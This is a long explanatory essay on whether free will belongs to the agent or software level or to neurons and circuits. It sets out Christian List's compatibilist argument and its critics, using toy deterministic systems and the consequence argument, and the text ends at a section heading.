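# Is free will found in the software or in the neurons? Levels of description and agency in humans and AI systems

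## What is the argument, and what are levels of description?

Free will is the capacity of an agent to choose among several courses of action and to control what it does. Someone who chooses coffee in the morning, and could have chosen tea, exercises this capacity. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone has it if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human decisions. Computers that play chess, plan routes and hold conversations raise the same question more sharply, because their circuits are designed to follow fixed rules.

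One reply is that choosing belongs to a high level of description, that of mind or software, rather than to the level of neurons and circuits. A level of description is a vocabulary of states and laws for describing a system, such as voltages, program steps, or beliefs and goals. On this view, determinism at a lower level does not settle whether the system makes choices. The philosopher Christian List, of LMU Munich, has developed this reply at length.

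### One vote and one route

When a committee member raises her hand to vote yes on a proposal, a physiologist could say that neurons in her motor cortex fire, signals run down her spinal cord, muscles in her shoulder contract, and her arm goes up. A colleague would say that she wanted to save money, thought the proposal would do that, and decided to back it. Both descriptions of the event are true, but only the colleague's includes a decision.

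A navigation computer that recommends the ring road can be described at different levels. An electrical engineer can describe the voltages that rise and fall across its transistors. A programmer can describe a program that reads a map, adds up the expected travel time along each route and outputs the fastest route. This is the software level, whose terms are programs, data and the operations on them. List (2025) draws the same parallel in *Can AI systems have free will?*, arguing that neurons are the right level for some medical treatments but not for explaining how people vote, and that no software engineer could do without the level of programs.

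The driver might give another account of the computer, saying that it wants to get them home quickly, believes the bridge is closed, and has chosen the ring road. This account is at the agent level, which describes things in terms of beliefs, goals, options and choices. Few people doubt that this kind of description fits the committee member. For the navigation computer it may be only figurative, since the programmer has already explained the recommendation without it.

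### The terms

Determinism at a given level is the thesis that the state at one time and the laws of that level allow only one future. The usual example is an ideal clock, in which the current position of every gear determines where the hands will be in an hour. Whether physics is deterministic remains an open question. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, gives the example of a photon that meets a half-transparent mirror and has a 50% chance of passing through. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing in the past determines whether it passes through, while on some rival interpretations hidden variables do. Computers are a clearer case of determinism. Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, pointed out that quantum irregularities in a digital machine cancel out instead of accumulating, unless someone builds in a device to amplify them.

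Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting on beliefs. One of Dennett's examples is a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and heads for the cheese.

In philosophers' terms, higher levels supervene on lower ones, which means that nothing can differ at a higher level unless something also differs at a lower level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because these supervene on the molecules. Its price can differ, because price depends on who painted it. If decisions supervene on physical facts, a second committee member who matched the first particle for particle, in matching surroundings, could not have reached a different decision.

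The reverse does not hold, because many different low-level states can amount to the same higher-level state. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Pain is the common example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, since states with nothing in common physically might all be pain. List's example is wanting chocolate and believing that there is some in the kitchen, which many different patterns of neurons could realize. Coarse-graining means grouping many low-level states into one higher-level state and ignoring the differences between them. A single temperature reading, for example, stands for a vast set of arrangements of molecules that share a mean kinetic energy and perhaps little else.

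Let *s* be a complete low-level state of a system and *f(s)* the corresponding higher-level state. Supervenience means that *f* is a function, so each *s* yields exactly one *f(s)*. Multiple realizability means that *f* is many-to-one, so two different low-level states can yield the same *f(s)*. Coarse-graining is the step from *s* to *f(s)*, and it loses information because *f(s)* alone does not determine *s*.

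List argues that even if everything at higher levels supervenes on the low level, we shouldn't try to explain everything in low-level terms. His more persuasive argument uses an example about taxis. A passenger asks one driver for Victoria Station and, the next day, another driver for King's Cross, and arrives at the right station both times. It would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible in practice, to describe what the two trips have in common in terms of neurons, muscles and engine parts. It is easy in terms of beliefs and goals, because each driver understood the request and meant to carry it out.

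List gave a more mathematical answer in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. Any ordinary language has only countably many expressions, as many as there are whole numbers. A system with infinitely many low-level states has uncountably many sets of such states, and every higher-level property corresponds to some set. Almost all of those sets therefore have no description in the low-level language. This shows that supervenience doesn't guarantee a translation, but it shows much less about beliefs and goals, which are hardly a random selection from all possible sets. List allows that the reductionist might be lucky enough to find low-level descriptions for them.

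### Stances and levels

Dennett classified descriptions of a system by the strategy, or stance, used to predict its behavior. In his example, a person plays against a chess computer. From the physical stance, the player would work out the machine's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature. Though possible in principle, this is hopelessly difficult, so people mostly keep this stance for breakdowns, such as when the machine isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the player follows the program and assumes that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the player predicts the most rational move, given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the machine's information about the board. This also assumes that the program is well designed, and it fails when the program has a weakness. Even so, Dennett already thought in 1971 that it was the only workable way to predict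 the best chess programs. The same person can use all three stances without contradiction, taking the intentional stance as an opponent, the design stance as a programmer, and the physical stance as a repairer.

The vision scientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), sorted descriptions by the question they answer. His example is a supermarket cash register.

- *What does it compute, and why?* It adds. Addition is the right operation because the order of the goods should not change the bill, nor should paying for them in two piles, and a returned item should cancel out.
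- *By what representation and algorithm?* It might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry.
- *In what hardware?* Wires and transistors, though a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm.

Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The number of levels is partly a matter of choice. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an earlier working paper by Marr, had four.

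The two schemes do not match exactly. Marr's top level is closest to the intentional stance, since both involve identifying a task and what would count as doing it well. But we can fully explain the cash register, including its purpose, without attributing any beliefs to it, so a system can have a software level without containing an agent.

### What free will requires

List defines free will by three conditions. He takes each to be necessary and the three together to be sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning.

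To have free will, a system must have *intentional agency*, the capacity to act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must also have *alternative possibilities*, more than one course of action that it could take. Finally, it must have *causal control*: its intentional states must be the difference-making causes of what it does. A state is a difference-making cause if, in relevantly similar circumstances, the effect occurs when the state is present and doesn't occur when it is absent. For example, when a committee member raises an arm to vote yes, the arm would have stayed down without the intention to vote yes, and would go up again with that intention in similar circumstances. By contrast, no intention causes a knee to jerk when a doctor taps it with a hammer.

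Courts rely on much the same distinctions when they treat a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker. The conditions do not include consciousness, and a system can meet them without being morally responsible. List thinks it plausible that great apes have free will in this sense, though they lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires.

Some sceptics set far stricter conditions for free will than List does, such as choices exempt from the laws of nature or control over everything that ever shaped one's character, and no human being could meet them. Some compatibilists ask for less than List and drop the requirement of alternative possibilities. List keeps it because he thinks free will without real options is watered down, so he has the harder job of finding those options in a world that may be deterministic.

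### The argument in steps

List answers the worry about determinism and also offers a positive case for free will. Put together, the two run roughly like this:

1. Free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control.
2. These are properties of a system at the agent level. Nobody should expect to find them in a description of neurons or transistors.
3. Determinism is relative to a level. A system can be deterministic in its low-level description and have more than one possible future in its agent-level description.
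4. So determinism in the neurons or circuits does not by itself show that a system lacks free will.
5. If the best explanation of a system's behaviour cannot do without agency, options and control, and is compatible with the rest of science, there is reason (at least provisionally) to take them as real.
6. The best explanations of human behaviour, from economics to history, cannot do without them.
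7. So there is reason to think that human beings have free will.

Anyone who wants the same conclusion about a computer has to replace step 6 with a claim about that computer, and then defend it.

Step 5 goes beyond Dennett's 1971 position. When Dennett called the chess computer an intentional system, he meant only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps predict what it will do. He thought the question of whether it really had them was misplaced. List treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, not its definition. He also sets a stricter test, which the chess computer fails.

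Three claims in this argument are easy to confuse: that agency is a property of the higher level (step 2), that low-level determinism does not rule it out (step 4), and that a given system has it (step 7, for human beings). Each needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one and reject another.

On List's account, even if every atom in a coin moves deterministically, heads and tails are both still possible at the level of tosses and outcomes. The coin lacks agency because it has no beliefs or goals and does not choose heads, not because its atoms are deterministic. List told Carroll that openness at a high level does not amount to free will without the other two conditions. Likewise, even if deterministic circuits are no obstacle to choice, it does not follow that the navigation computer makes choices.

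A critic can also agree that agency belongs to the higher level and still think that determinism destroys it, because if the neurons fix what a person will do, she has nothing left to choose between. List often compares free will with unemployment, which is real even though it appears nowhere in quantum mechanics. The comparison supports step 2 well but does little for step 4, because a person can be unemployed in a world with only one possible future, whereas choice as List defines it needs at least two. The answer to the critic therefore has to come from step 3. The objection List describes as the most common is directed at that step, and holds that openness at the higher level is only ignorance of the lower one.

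### Who or what would have free will

If a computer met the three conditions, List would attribute free will to the agent that the computer implements when it runs the software, not to the physical device or any part of it. His view therefore doesn't commit him to saying that a phone could acquire free will because its owner installed an app, which he finds odd. He treats people the same way, attributing free will to the committee member as an agent and not to her brain, which is part of the hardware that implements her. "In the software" is only a rough label for where List locates free will, because a program that isn't running makes no choices.

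### Where philosophers stand

Sceptics such as Robert Sapolsky and Sam Harris hold that free will is an illusion, because physical processes produce everything people do. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Libertarians (in the non-political sense) are incompatibilists who think people do have free will, and therefore that the future is open.

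*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on a 2020 survey of philosophers' views. Of the 1,758 respondents to the question on free will, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will (PhilPapers, *Free will*).

That is not a majority for List's argument, since some compatibilists think free will doesn't require alternative possibilities. List's own position is unusual. He thinks free will is compatible with determinism in physics, but he agrees with libertarians that it requires real alternatives, which he locates at the level of agency. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *Free Will Is Real*, that a vindication of strict determinism in psychology, as opposed to physics, would count against free will.

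## Can a system be deterministic in its circuits and still have an open future as an agent?

It is mathematically possible for a system to be deterministic in its circuits and still have an open future as an agent. List (2014), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, builds a small model in which every low-level state has exactly one future while some agent-level states have several. The model doesn't establish whether any particular brain or computer is like this, or whether this kind of openness is useful for choosing.

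### From states to possibilities

The construction begins with a set of low-level states and a series of times. A history assigns one state to each time, giving a complete record of what the system does. The laws permit only some histories. The low level is deterministic if any two permitted histories *h* and *h′* that agree at every time up to some time *t* also agree at every later time, so that *h* = *h′*.

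The map *f* takes each low-level state to a higher-level one, here an agent-level state. For List, an agent-level state describes a person and her large-scale surroundings in the terms of the best available theory of human agency. Applying *f* at every moment turns a low-level history *h* into an agent-level history, whose state at time *t* is *f(h(t))*. An agent-level history is possible only if some permitted low-level history yields it, so nothing can happen at the agent level that the low-level laws forbid.

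An act is possible for an agent at time *t* if it occurs in at least one possible agent-level history that matches the actual one up to *t*. The committee member can vote no if she does so in a possible history that matches her actual one in every agent-level respect so far. She has alternatives if she votes no in one such history and yes in another.

Two low-level histories may differ from the start in some detail of a voter's neurons and still yield the same agent-level history for years, because *f*, which maps low-level states to agent-level states, leaves out that detail. If the difference eventually leads to different votes, the agent-level history branches at that point, although no low-level history ever branches.

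### A machine with four bits

Suppose a machine stores four bits. At each step it moves the first bit to the end, so 0110 becomes 1100, then 1001, then 0011, and then 0110 again. The first bit controls a display, and a cover hides the other three. The higher-level description includes only what the display shows.

Of the 16 low-level states, 8 show 0. Four of these have a 1 in second place and will show 1 next, and the other four will show 0 again. For example, 0110 and 0010 both show 0 now, but one step later the first shows 1 and the second shows 0. The higher level is therefore not deterministic, even though the low level is.

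But the openness soon runs out. This is what happens when the machine starts at 0110:

| Display so far | Starting states still in play | Next display |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 or 1 |
| 0, 1 | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

After four observations, the display has shown every bit, and the sequence then repeats forever. The future is open only while the higher-level history is compatible with several low-level states. This fits a general result derived in List and Pivato's *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015): as a history gets longer, possibilities can drop out but never come back.

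The example also shows how two versions of the definition differ. The formal version conditions on the whole agent-level history so far. In his article on AI systems, List conditions only on the current higher-level state. If we hold fixed only that the display now shows 0, then 8 low-level states are possible at every step, and the next display is always open. That seems to count too much as open, since anyone who had watched the first four steps could predict the thousandth, so the history version is better. The two versions probably differ less for people, because a person's current agent-level state includes much of what she remembers.

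The history version has the awkward consequence that a closed, deterministic digital machine eventually runs out of open steps. Whenever the next display is open, seeing it excludes at least one starting state, so a machine with *N* low-level states can have at most *N* − 1 open steps, and often has far fewer. A gigabyte of memory that rotated one place a billion times a second, with the same sort of display, would have no open steps left after about eight seconds. Other programs could spread their open steps over a much longer time. Real computers also receive messages and sensor readings, so low-level differences in their surroundings can keep their futures open.

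A system with infinitely many low-level states can stay open at the higher level forever. List and Pivato's *Emergent Chance* (2015) describes a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, a number up to ½ doubles, and any larger number *s* becomes 2 − 2*s*. Starting at 1/7, the system goes to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, and back to 2/7. The higher-level description records only A for the lower half of the range and B for the upper half, which gives A, A, B, B, A, B and so on. After *t* letters, the starting numbers consistent with the letters so far form an interval of length 1/2^*t*. Half of that interval leads to A next and half to B, so every sequence of As and Bs is possible. If intervals of equal length count as equally likely, each letter behaves like a fair coin toss. Dividing the range more finely does not remove the openness, as long as the number of groups is finite.

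### When the higher level is deterministic too

Coarse-graining, which groups a system's low-level states into higher-level ones, does not always make its future open. In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, Butterfield (2012) says the two levels "mesh" if all the low-level states in a group evolve into states that also share a group. The higher level then has its own deterministic law, which it lacks if states from one group evolve into several different groups.

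The four-bit display fails this condition because states that show 0 can lead to different displays at the next step. Other groupings of the same 16 states meet it. Grouping them by the number of 1s works, because rotation never changes that number. A less trivial grouping records whether the first and third bits match and whether the second and fourth match. Each rotation swaps the two answers, so the higher-level state at one step determines the next. Whether the circuit's future is open therefore depends on how its states are grouped.

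Butterfield considers repairing a failed grouping by splitting each group according to where its members go, but warns that the new groups may scatter too. Here, the first split produces groups whose members share their first two bits, and these groups scatter at the next step. After three rounds, every group contains a single low-level state, so no higher level is left.

Failure to mesh need not be mysterious. One of Butterfield's examples is the pilot-wave theory, a rival interpretation of quantum mechanics in which particles have definite positions and move deterministically. If we leave out the positions, the remaining description is indeterministic, with the same probabilities as standard quantum mechanics. He thinks a compatibilist can take free will to involve this sort of openness, and recommends List's defence of the idea.

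But if almost any crude description of a system can make its future open, List needs a reason for his choice of grouping other than that it gives the answer he wants. His reason is again that the best explanations of human behaviour have to include options. He has in mind psychologically realistic versions of decision theory, in which adding or removing an option can change what a person is likely to do even if she would never have picked it. He argues that this is hard to make sense of unless she could in some sense have picked it.

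He told Horgan that a deterministic psychology would count against free will, but he thinks we are unlikely to get one. He points out that genes, upbringing and education rarely explain more than part of the variation in people's behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies he has in mind measure only a handful of variables, while his definition holds fixed the entire agent-level history, including every belief and wish the person has ever had. Some of the unexplained variation could come from agent-level facts that nobody measured.

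Conversely, the lower level can be random while the higher one is regular. In Butterfield's example, Brownian motion, atoms buffet a larger particle at random. The particle's path is unpredictable, but the probability distribution of its position follows a deterministic equation. Durham (2018) gives a small example in *Emergent deterministic systems*. Two solids, each with three oscillators, share six units of energy that move around at random. Of the 462 equally likely arrangements, 100 divide the energy evenly, and only 28 put all of it in the second solid. With thousands of oscillators, nearly all the arrangements are very close to an even split, so someone who measured only the energy of each solid would see almost perfect regularity.

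So random circuits could run a dependable program. Adding noise to a computer's transistors would not give an agent any options if the noise averaged out before it reached the agent level.

### Is the openness only ignorance?

The physicist Bricmont's *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* disputes the claim that chaos theory has refuted determinism, but much of its argument can also be used against List's account. Bricmont argues that determinism concerns how nature behaves, while predictability concerns what people can observe and compute. If someone locks a clock in a drawer, nobody can tell where its hands will be, but the clock has not become indeterministic. Whether determinism is true depends on the fundamental laws, and Bricmont thinks it is useless to discuss it in any other terms. He uses the physicist E. T. Jaynes's term "Mind Projection Fallacy" for the mistake of treating one's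 own ignorance as indeterminism in nature.

Bricmont's example of chaos closely resembles the system with As and Bs. In it, a number between 0 and 1 is multiplied by ten and the whole-number part is dropped, so that the decimal digits all move one place to the left. He presents this as a perfect case of a system that is deterministic and yet unpredictable. List and Pivato, who have no mathematical disagreement with him, present theirs as a case of objective chance.

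List and Pivato reply to this objection with a test. A probability expresses mere ignorance if it would become 0 or 1 for someone who knew the complete history so far, *at the level in question*. Suppose a gambler is about to throw two dice. The chance of a pair of ones is 1/36, and knowing about earlier throws wouldn't change that. She then throws them behind a screen. For someone on the other side the probability is still 1/36, but now it reflects only his ignorance, because the result is already part of the history. Similarly, the police may give one probability that there will be pickpocketing at the station tomorrow and another that Jones committed last month's murder. A full record of human events up to now would settle whether Jones did it, but not whether there will be pickpocketing tomorrow. List and Pivato argue that we lose this distinction if determinism in the particles makes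 every higher-level probability a matter of ignorance.

They also answer the objection that a full description of the particles would have settled the throw in advance. They argue that chances at the level of dice and tables are conditional on facts at that level, and that bringing in the particles is a category mistake because it mixes two vocabularies.

The distinction is real, but Bricmont could accept it and still call both kinds of uncertainty ignorance. A perfect record of large-scale events would remove the first kind, while only knowledge of the particles would remove the second. List and Pivato claim that, once we have fixed on a level, the chances at that level do not depend on anyone's opinions. They do not claim that the higher level is itself objective, and they allow that people might need it only because their minds are limited.

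The four-bit machine also gives the critic some support. By the test, the next display is a matter of chance for the first three steps and certain after that. Yet the machine does exactly the same thing at step 200 as at step 2, and the only difference is that it has a longer past.

List and Pivato give a more extreme case in their proof that any indeterministic system could rest on a deterministic one. They imagine a low level that consists of a book and a clock. The book contains the whole higher-level history, past and future, and the clock shows how far that history has got. This low level is fully deterministic, but the higher level still branches because many possible books agree up to the present page. If the committee member lived in such a world, her vote would already be in the book, yet by List's definition she could still vote either way. Many readers will take that as a reason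 to reject the definition. A defender can answer that her vote would be settled in advance in any deterministic world, and that the example only makes this more vivid.

I think the charge of ignorance is half right. Higher-level openness depends on leaving out low-level facts, but not on what anyone knows. The laws and the grouping together determine which histories branch, so a perfect observer of the higher level would find the same branches. Defenders of the consequence argument dispute whether this is enough for someone to have been able to do otherwise. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agent level, given assumptions to which List is committed. Such an argument needs more than determinism and supervenience, because the four-bit machine has both and its display still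 branches.

### Coins, weather and Martin Luther

Even if higher-level openness is real, it is not enough for choice. Everything that meteorologists could record today may be consistent with both rain and sunshine tomorrow, but the atmosphere doesn't choose between them. The four-bit machine, like the coin, has this openness too and doesn't choose its outcome.

An agent's open future can include outcomes that are not options for her. When a beginner throws a dart, her agent-level history may be consistent with a bullseye, but she cannot hit one at will. The philosopher David Storrs-Fox suggested to List a stricter definition that would deal with such cases, under which an agent can do something only if it is possible at the agent level and she would succeed if she tried. List leaves out the second condition for simplicity, but says his argument would still hold with it.

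Even if everything about a person so far is consistent with either of two actions, List argues that the one she takes can be a choice rather than a fluke, because it may be the only one she can fully endorse. His example is Martin Luther, who reaffirmed his criticism of the Catholic Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. On List's reading, Luther could have renounced his criticism, but reaffirming it was the only course he could fully endorse. Decision theorists make the same distinction when they first identify the actions open to an agent and then ask which are rational given the agent's beliefs and preferences.

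List accepts that this answer limits Luther's freedom. Luther could have done otherwise, but only by acting against his convictions. That may be less freedom than some people hope for, but it is more than the weather has, because the weather has no convictions to explain which branch it takes.

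## If physics fixes everything, could the agent really have done otherwise?

The answer depends on how much of the past we hold fixed. In List's model, an agent can have more than one possible action if we hold fixed only the agent-level facts so far. If we also hold fixed the exact state of every particle, she has only one if determinism is true. Incompatibilists think we have to hold everything fixed, and their best-known argument for this is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument.

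### The consequence argument

If determinism is true, the laws of nature, together with the state of the world before anyone was born, imply everything people do now. Nobody has a choice about the laws or the distant past, so nobody has a choice about what they do.

Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, present the version that philosophers discuss most, from van Inwagen's book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Here N*p* means that *p* is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. The symbol □ means "it is logically necessary that", and → means "if … then". The argument uses two rules:

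- *Alpha:* from □*p*, infer N*p*. Nobody has a choice about a logical necessity.
- *Beta:* from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*. If nobody has a choice about whether a volcano erupts, or about whether an eruption would bury the village, then nobody has a choice about whether the village ends up under ash.

Let *P* be a complete description of the world at some time before people existed, *L* a statement of the laws of nature, and *V* the proposition that the committee member votes yes.

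1. □((*P* & *L*) → *V*). This follows from determinism.
2. □(*P* → (*L* → *V*)). This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(*P* → (*L* → *V*)), from step 2 by Alpha.
4. N*P*. Nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(*L* → *V*), from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. N*L*. Nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. N*V*, from steps 5 and 6 by Beta.

So she had no choice about voting yes, and the same reasoning applies to every other human act.

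Some critics attack Beta with counterexamples of the kind McKay and Johnson published in 1996. Suppose someone could toss a coin but leaves it in her pocket. She can't make it land heads, so she has no choice about the fact that it doesn't, and the same goes for tails. But she has a choice about whether it lands at all. Alpha and Beta together wrongly imply that she has none. Van Inwagen revised the argument in response.

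Traditional compatibilists more often reject one of the premises. In Cyr and Gilley's terms, "multiple pasts" compatibilists reject step 4 and hold that if the committee member had voted no, the past would have been different. "Local miracle" compatibilists reject step 6 and hold that the laws would have been different. Both groups claim only that the possible worlds in which she votes no have a different past, or different laws, from ours, not that she can change the past or break a law. Many philosophers still find this unacceptable, since the actual past and laws do seem to limit what anyone can do.

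### Is the argument a category mistake?

In *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, List (2019) argues that the consequence argument confuses two levels of description. *P* and *L* belong to physics, while N and *V* belong to the agent level. If we restate everything in physical terms, we can show that only one physical future is possible, but we have said nothing about choice. If we restate everything in agent-level terms, we need the premise that a person's psychological past and the laws of psychology determine her vote, which List thinks is false. Van Inwagen's conclusion follows only if we mix the two levels, and List doubts that mixed claims such as N*P* are even well formed.

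List also rejects the usual compatibilist reinterpretations of "could have". Some compatibilists would say the committee member could have voted no because she had a general disposition to do so in suitable circumstances. His counterexample is a pianist who normally plays a Mozart sonata without a mistake but freezes at an audition. She has the disposition, yet it seems wrong to say she could have played well that day.

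The charge of a category mistake looks too strong. Cyr and Gilley point out that we can sensibly ask whether anyone has a choice about there being beer in the fridge. We can ask the same about an electron being in a collider at CERN, since it may be there because somebody pressed a button. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, describes a person who can try to stop a virus spreading but cannot stop it mutating. That description sounds true, even though mutation is a physical event.

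Birch adds that supervenience is itself a claim about two levels, so List can't ban all such claims. List accepts sentences that join the levels with "if" or "and", and objects only to putting a physical statement under an agent-level operator such as N. But the electron and virus examples do put a physical statement under such an operator.

### Birch's cross-level version

Birch then rebuilds the consequence argument in a slightly expanded version of List's own framework. He treats a world as a pair (*h*, *a*), where *h* is a physical history and *a* is an agent-level history. The pair matches if the mapping between levels takes *h* to *a*. Some logically possible pairs don't match. For instance, the particles might move as they would in a yes vote while the person votes no. Let Ψ be the statement that the pair matches.

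The argument also needs a definition of which worlds are open, or accessible, to the agent. List's definition holds fixed only the agent-level past. Birch objects that this assumes compatibilism from the start, because it rules by definition that the physical past doesn't limit what agents can do. He concludes that List has given a formal representation of compatibilism but no argument for it. Birch himself leaves accessibility between agent-level histories undefined, and adds two bridging principles:

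- *Bridging Principle 1:* a world (*h′*, *a′*) is accessible to the agent from (*h*, *a*) at *t* if and only if *a′* is accessible from *a* at the agent level and *h′* is accessible from *h* at the physical level. The physical condition means that *h* and *h′* have the same physical past up to *t*.
- *Bridging Principle 2:* a proposition of any kind, physical, agent-level or mixed, is possible for the agent if and only if it is true in some world accessible to her.

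N*p* now means that *p* is true in every accessible world. This makes Beta valid, because if *p* and *p* → *q* are both true in all of those worlds, so is *q*. The coin is also no longer a counterexample. If the agent can toss it, then it lands heads or tails in some accessible world, so she has a choice about at least one of the two.

With □ now meaning "true in every logically possible pair, at every time", the new argument has nine steps:

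| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((*P* & *L* & Ψ) → *V*) | Determinism and supervenience |
| 2 | □(*P* → (*L* → (Ψ → *V*))) | Step 1 rearranged |
| 3 | N(*P* → (*L* → (Ψ → *V*))) | Alpha |
| 4 | N*P* | Fixed Past |
| 5 | N(*L* → (Ψ → *V*)) | Beta, from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | N*L* | Fixed Laws |
| 7 | N(Ψ → *V*) | Beta, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | NΨ | Fixed Mapping |
| 9 | N*V* | Beta, from 7 and 8 |

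Fixed Mapping is the new premise. It rules out mismatched worlds, so the committee member can't vote no while her particles do what they do in a yes vote. List can hardly deny Fixed Mapping, because his model depends on supervenience. He can't easily deny Fixed Laws either, because he counts only histories that obey the physical laws.

That leaves Fixed Past. In List's model, the worlds in which she votes no share her agent-level past but have a different physical past, so *P* is false in them. Similarly, the four-bit machine's display can show something else next only if the hidden bits were different all along. Fixed Past follows from Bridging Principle 1, which admits only worlds with the same physical past. A defender of List therefore has to reject that principle, and could replace it with a weaker one that counts a world as accessible if its agent-level past matches ours, its physical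 history obeys the laws, and the two histories are consistent with each other. Steps 6 and 8 would still hold, but the argument would fail at step 4.

Birch accepts that denying the bridging principles avoids his conclusion, but he expects many compatibilists to dislike this option, because they agree that nobody can do what is physically impossible. But the weaker principle doesn't allow anyone to break a law of physics. The only extra acts it counts as possible are those that are impossible *given the exact physical past*, and whether that past limits what agents can do is in dispute. So Birch's principle assumes an answer to that question about as much as List's definition does. His argument does show that someone can state the consequence argument across levels without any obvious confusion, and which premise List has to give up.

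### Giving up the past

Cyr and Gilley make the same complaint more bluntly. They argue that List must give up either the fixed past or the fixed laws, as traditional compatibilists do, but that he neither says so nor explains why his version has fewer drawbacks. They call such positions "easy" compatibilism. Since List keeps the laws, he must give up the fixed past. Deterministic histories never branch, so any history in which the committee member votes no must differ physically from the actual one at every earlier moment, back to the beginning of the universe.

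Cyr and Gilley compare this to a video game in which several strings of code can produce the same game state. A player thinks she can bring about either of two outcomes, but the string that is running leads to one, and only a different string would have led to the other. They think a player who learned this would be right to conclude that she had no real alternative.

Gebharter makes a similar point with a probabilistic model. In his example, a system can follow one of three deterministic physical courses, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second and third look the same at the agent level until the last step, when they lead to different agent-level states. Given their shared agent-level past, the second outcome has a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and the third 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the agent seems to have two possible futures.

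But the system is on only one of the courses. If we give that course a probability of 1, a single agent-level history remains. Gebharter concludes that the original probabilities expressed only ignorance, and that they could explain why people *feel* free but not show that people *are* free. The arithmetic is right, but giving the actual course a probability of 1 is another way of holding the physical past fixed, so the model assumes the premise that List has to reject.

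### Atoms, slits and everyday speech

*Compatibilist Libertarianism* (Wright, 2022) tries to show that our ordinary use of "could" already depends on what particles could do. Suppose a woman in London wonders on Friday whether to visit a friend in Manchester, then stays at home. If determinism is true, the atoms in her body could not have been in Manchester on Saturday. If her atoms could not have been there, her body could not have been there. If her body could not have been there, she could not have gone. The argument connects the levels of particles and agents only through conditional statements, which List allows.

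Wright uses his "atomic slit" case to support the disputed step, the one from atoms to body. A deterministic machine fires atoms at a slit. If an atom gets through, a red light comes on, and if it hits the surrounding surface, a green light comes on. Someone who watches only the lights might say before each firing that either could come on. Now suppose a detector measures each atom's velocity after release, and scientists have learned from many trials which velocities lead to which light. Once they know an atom will pass through, it seems wrong to say the green light could still come on.

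A defender of List has a good answer to this version. The detector's reading is a large-scale fact, so once it exists, List's definition holds it fixed too, and he can agree that the green light is no longer possible. The same is true for a player who learns which string of code is running. But Wright also describes the case in hindsight, without a detector. The red light has come on, so we know that this particular atom was always going to pass through, yet List still has to say that the green light could have come on. That sounds odd as a remark about this atom, even if it sounds fine about firings of this general kind.

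Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, draws a more modest conclusion from a similar case. Afia, a physicist, once thought about becoming a lawyer. Someone who asks whether she could have become one might mean whether she had the talents and temperament a lawyer needs, whether a legal career was consistent with her psychological states at the time, or whether she had access to a course of physical and psychological events that would have led there. Determinism threatens only the last. Menges sees no reason to think that the second reading, which is List's, is more natural than the third.

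List also supports his view with an example adapted from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. A judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a philosopher replies that he could not have, given the whole microphysical history up to the crime. The philosopher has plainly misunderstood the question. Menges answers that a judge wants to know what is legally relevant, which may not be what everyone else wants to know.

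Ordinary speech is therefore unlikely to settle the matter. Compatibilists and incompatibilists have long disagreed about whether "could have done otherwise" means "in exactly the actual circumstances". In *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, Elzein and Pernu (2017) explain that List's view seemed promising because it appears to grant the incompatibilist reading and still show that determinism doesn't threaten free will. They argue that it doesn't break the deadlock, because the two sides still disagree about whether the actual circumstances include the state of the particles, as incompatibilists think and List denies.

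### What blame requires

Many people care about free will because they care about blame. Wright argues that even if the best theories of behaviour need options, these may not be the kind that make blame fair. Explaining a practice does not justify it. An anthropologist can explain an ancient ritual by what its followers believed without giving anyone a reason to perform it. In correspondence with Wright, List replied that responsibility belongs to the agent level, so we should look for its conditions there. Wright agrees that we talk about responsibility in agent-level terms but thinks responsibility might still require something that determinism rules out.

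Menges goes further and argues that List's options are the wrong kind. Imagine two physicists, Charlie and Dadi, in two very similar worlds. Each kills Afia to stop her winning the Nobel Prize before him. They have the same desires, doubts and line of thought. The only difference is that Charlie's desire had two possible physical realizations, one of which would have led him to spare her, while each of Dadi's mental states had only one. On List's definition, Charlie could have done otherwise and Dadi could not. If blame requires free will, Charlie may deserve blame but Dadi doesn't. Menges finds this hard to believe, because no difference between the two men seems morally relevant.

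List could accept the result. Dadi's psychology is deterministic while he plans the murder, and List already grants that deterministic psychology would count against free will. The philosopher Susan Wolf also held that psychological determinism threatens responsibility while physical determinism does not. But the example makes the distinction between Dadi and Charlie look arbitrary, because Charlie's extra option depends entirely on a physical state he was never in.

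Menges recommends first asking the moral question of what kind of control a person must have for blame to be fair, and then using psychology to find out whether people have it. He does not reject levels of description.

### Other ways to leave facts out

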